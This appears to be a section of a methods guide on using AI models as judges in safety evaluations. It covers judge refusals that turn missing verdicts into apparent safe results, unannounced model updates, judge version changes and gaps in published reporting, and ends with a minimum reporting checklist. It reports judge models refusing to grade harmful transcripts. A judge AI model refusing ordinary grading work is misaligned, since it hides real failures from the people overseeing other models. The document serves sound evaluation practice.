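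Judges differ greatly in how often they refuse. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same questions about medical texts. One judge declined a quarter of them and another declined none. Providers also label refusals differently, so software that recognises only one provider's label will report a refusal rate of zero for the others. *JudgeSense* therefore records three separate outcomes: a verdict, a refusal and a reply that the software can't interpret.

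If the judge model refuses to score a transcript, Petri now saves the transcript with no score and a note of the refusal, whereas earlier versions crashed. If the model behind Petri's realism filter refuses, the filter approves the auditor's message. This keeps the conversation going but may let unrealistic messages through on the most sensitive topics.

Providers may also close the evaluator's account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful queries for judgment often led to suspensions, which was one reason the researchers tested only models with downloadable weights. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that six of nine model providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read that way. It helps to get written permission before the run and to validate a backup judge that the evaluator can host. Without a validated backup, changing judges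 halfway through would hold some models to a different standard from the rest.

### How a missing verdict becomes a safe one

Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain real failures. The judge refuses to grade 20 of the failures and 10 of the acceptable transcripts, and grades the rest correctly. It therefore flags 30 failures and leaves 30 transcripts without a verdict.

| Treatment of the missing verdicts | Calculation | Failure rate |
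|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 30 ÷ 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Leave them out | 30 ÷ 970 | 3.1% |
| Count them as failures | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6.0% |

The true rate is 5%. Counting missing verdicts as safe leaves out 40% of the failures. Excluding those verdicts from the calculation barely improves the estimate, because the judge refused 40% of the failures but only about 1% of the acceptable transcripts. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that missing verdicts are not a random sample, and they report worst-case limits alongside their estimates. The first and last rows here are those limits.

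The mistake can also reverse a comparison. If another model fails in 40 of 1,000 cases, but with milder material that the judge does not refuse to grade, its measured failure rate is 4%. It then looks worse than the first model, whose measured rate is 3%, although it fails less often.

Leaving out missing verdicts is acceptable when there are very few. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven model configurations on 205 financial tasks. Two configurations were each missing one grade, which the researchers left out and reported. A single missing grade could change a score by no more than about half a percentage point. If a safety test is missing 30 verdicts, the simplest solution is for a person to read those transcripts.

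### Models that change during the evaluation

A model's name doesn't always identify one fixed model. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Only two of the nine providers they studied published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model described in the safety report.

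A dated version name is safer, but the model behind it may still change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and repeated it with the same version in June. The effect was strong in May but exactly zero in all eight June repeats. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had changed the model without announcing it. That is possible, but a technical fault like those described above could also explain the zeros.

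Replacing a judge with its successor can do more harm than slightly changing how strict the scoring is. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score research proposals. The new Qwen judge was somewhat more lenient. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations might not have noticed the problem.

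Zhang and Yang recommend first testing a new judge on a fixed set of items, using about 200 calls. If the scores bunch together, the evaluator shouldn't use the judge. If the ranking of the items changes more than it does when the same judge rescores them, the evaluator should rescore everything with the new judge. If only the average has moved, adjusting the scale is enough. They chose their exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the thresholds need further testing.

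The same idea works within a single evaluation. The judge can score the human-labelled sample at the start and again at the end, and a large change in its verdicts suggests that the judge itself has changed. Some change is normal. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), rerunning two neighbouring versions of Claude Sonnet changed 5.2% of one version's verdicts and 14.7% of the other's. The evaluator should also mix the transcripts from all five models in each batch, so that an unannounced update to the judge doesn't affect only the models judged last.

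### What published papers leave out

Readers often can't tell whether any of this went wrong. Anand drew a sample from 628 papers published between 2024 and 2026 and found 227 that used a model judge to compare systems. About 20% of those reported whether the evaluation was run more than once, according to automated coding, and a person who checked 30 of the papers found 17%. Estimates of the share that reported any uncertainty ranged from 46% to 67%.

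In an audit of papers with judged comparisons, 91% named the judge, 70% gave the number of test cases, and about 39% specified the judge's version. The last figure is less certain because the human coder accepted many more descriptions as specific enough. The audit wasn't limited to safety papers, so they may do better or worse.

Even a reported confidence interval may be too narrow. Researchers often calculate it by resampling only the test cases, which ignores differences between judges. In Anand's data, this made the intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, also warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can misstate the uncertainty.

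### The minimum report

A reader needs at least six things to check a result:

1. **Model versions and settings.** These include the variant, reasoning setting and token limit for the models under test, the auditor and the judges. If a provider offers no dated version, the report should give the dates of use, as *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) does.

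2. **The judge's full prompt and cutoff.** When Wan and colleagues raised one judge's cutoff from 3 to 5, its agreement with the human labels fell from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.31.

3. **The judge's errors on each model under test.** The report should give sensitivity and the false-positive rate, with the number of human labels behind each.

4. **Missing verdicts for each model and judge.** Refusals, empty replies and unreadable replies need separate counts. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) keeps such verdicts as missing instead of assigning them a label.

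5. **Raw and corrected failure rates.** Both need confidence intervals, and the worst-case limits belong here if many verdicts are missing.

6. **Results without each judge.** The report should say whether the main conclusion survives when the evaluator removes each judge in turn.

The third item matters because an overall error rate can hide large differences between models. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt meant to make medical chatbots less overconfident, using GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 as judges. GPT-5.4-nano labelled far more answers unsafe than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but the gap was 54 percentage points for answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash and less than 5 for those from Grok 4.3. The choice of judge could change the comparison between Gemini and Grok by about 49 points. The prompt improved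 results under both judges, by 24.7 points under one and 13.1 under the other.

Removing judges one at a time shows whether a result depends on one of them. The family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured nearly halved without the Qwen judge, but rose to between 7.1 and 9.1 points when they removed any other judge. The preference therefore remains whichever judge is removed, but its size is uncertain. The check can also reveal a judge that makes the panel worse. In one of Kohli's tests, removing any one of six judges made the nine-judge panel more accurate.

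Removing a judge from a small panel requires care. Under the "any" rule, it can only reduce the number of flags, so the evaluator should check whether the models keep their order rather than whether the rates fall. Under a majority rule, going from three judges to two makes the rule stricter, because both remaining judges must agree. Showing each judge's results separately is clearer in that case, as *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) does in addition to removing judges. If the evaluation has only one judge, a second judge's verdicts on a random sample can replace this check.
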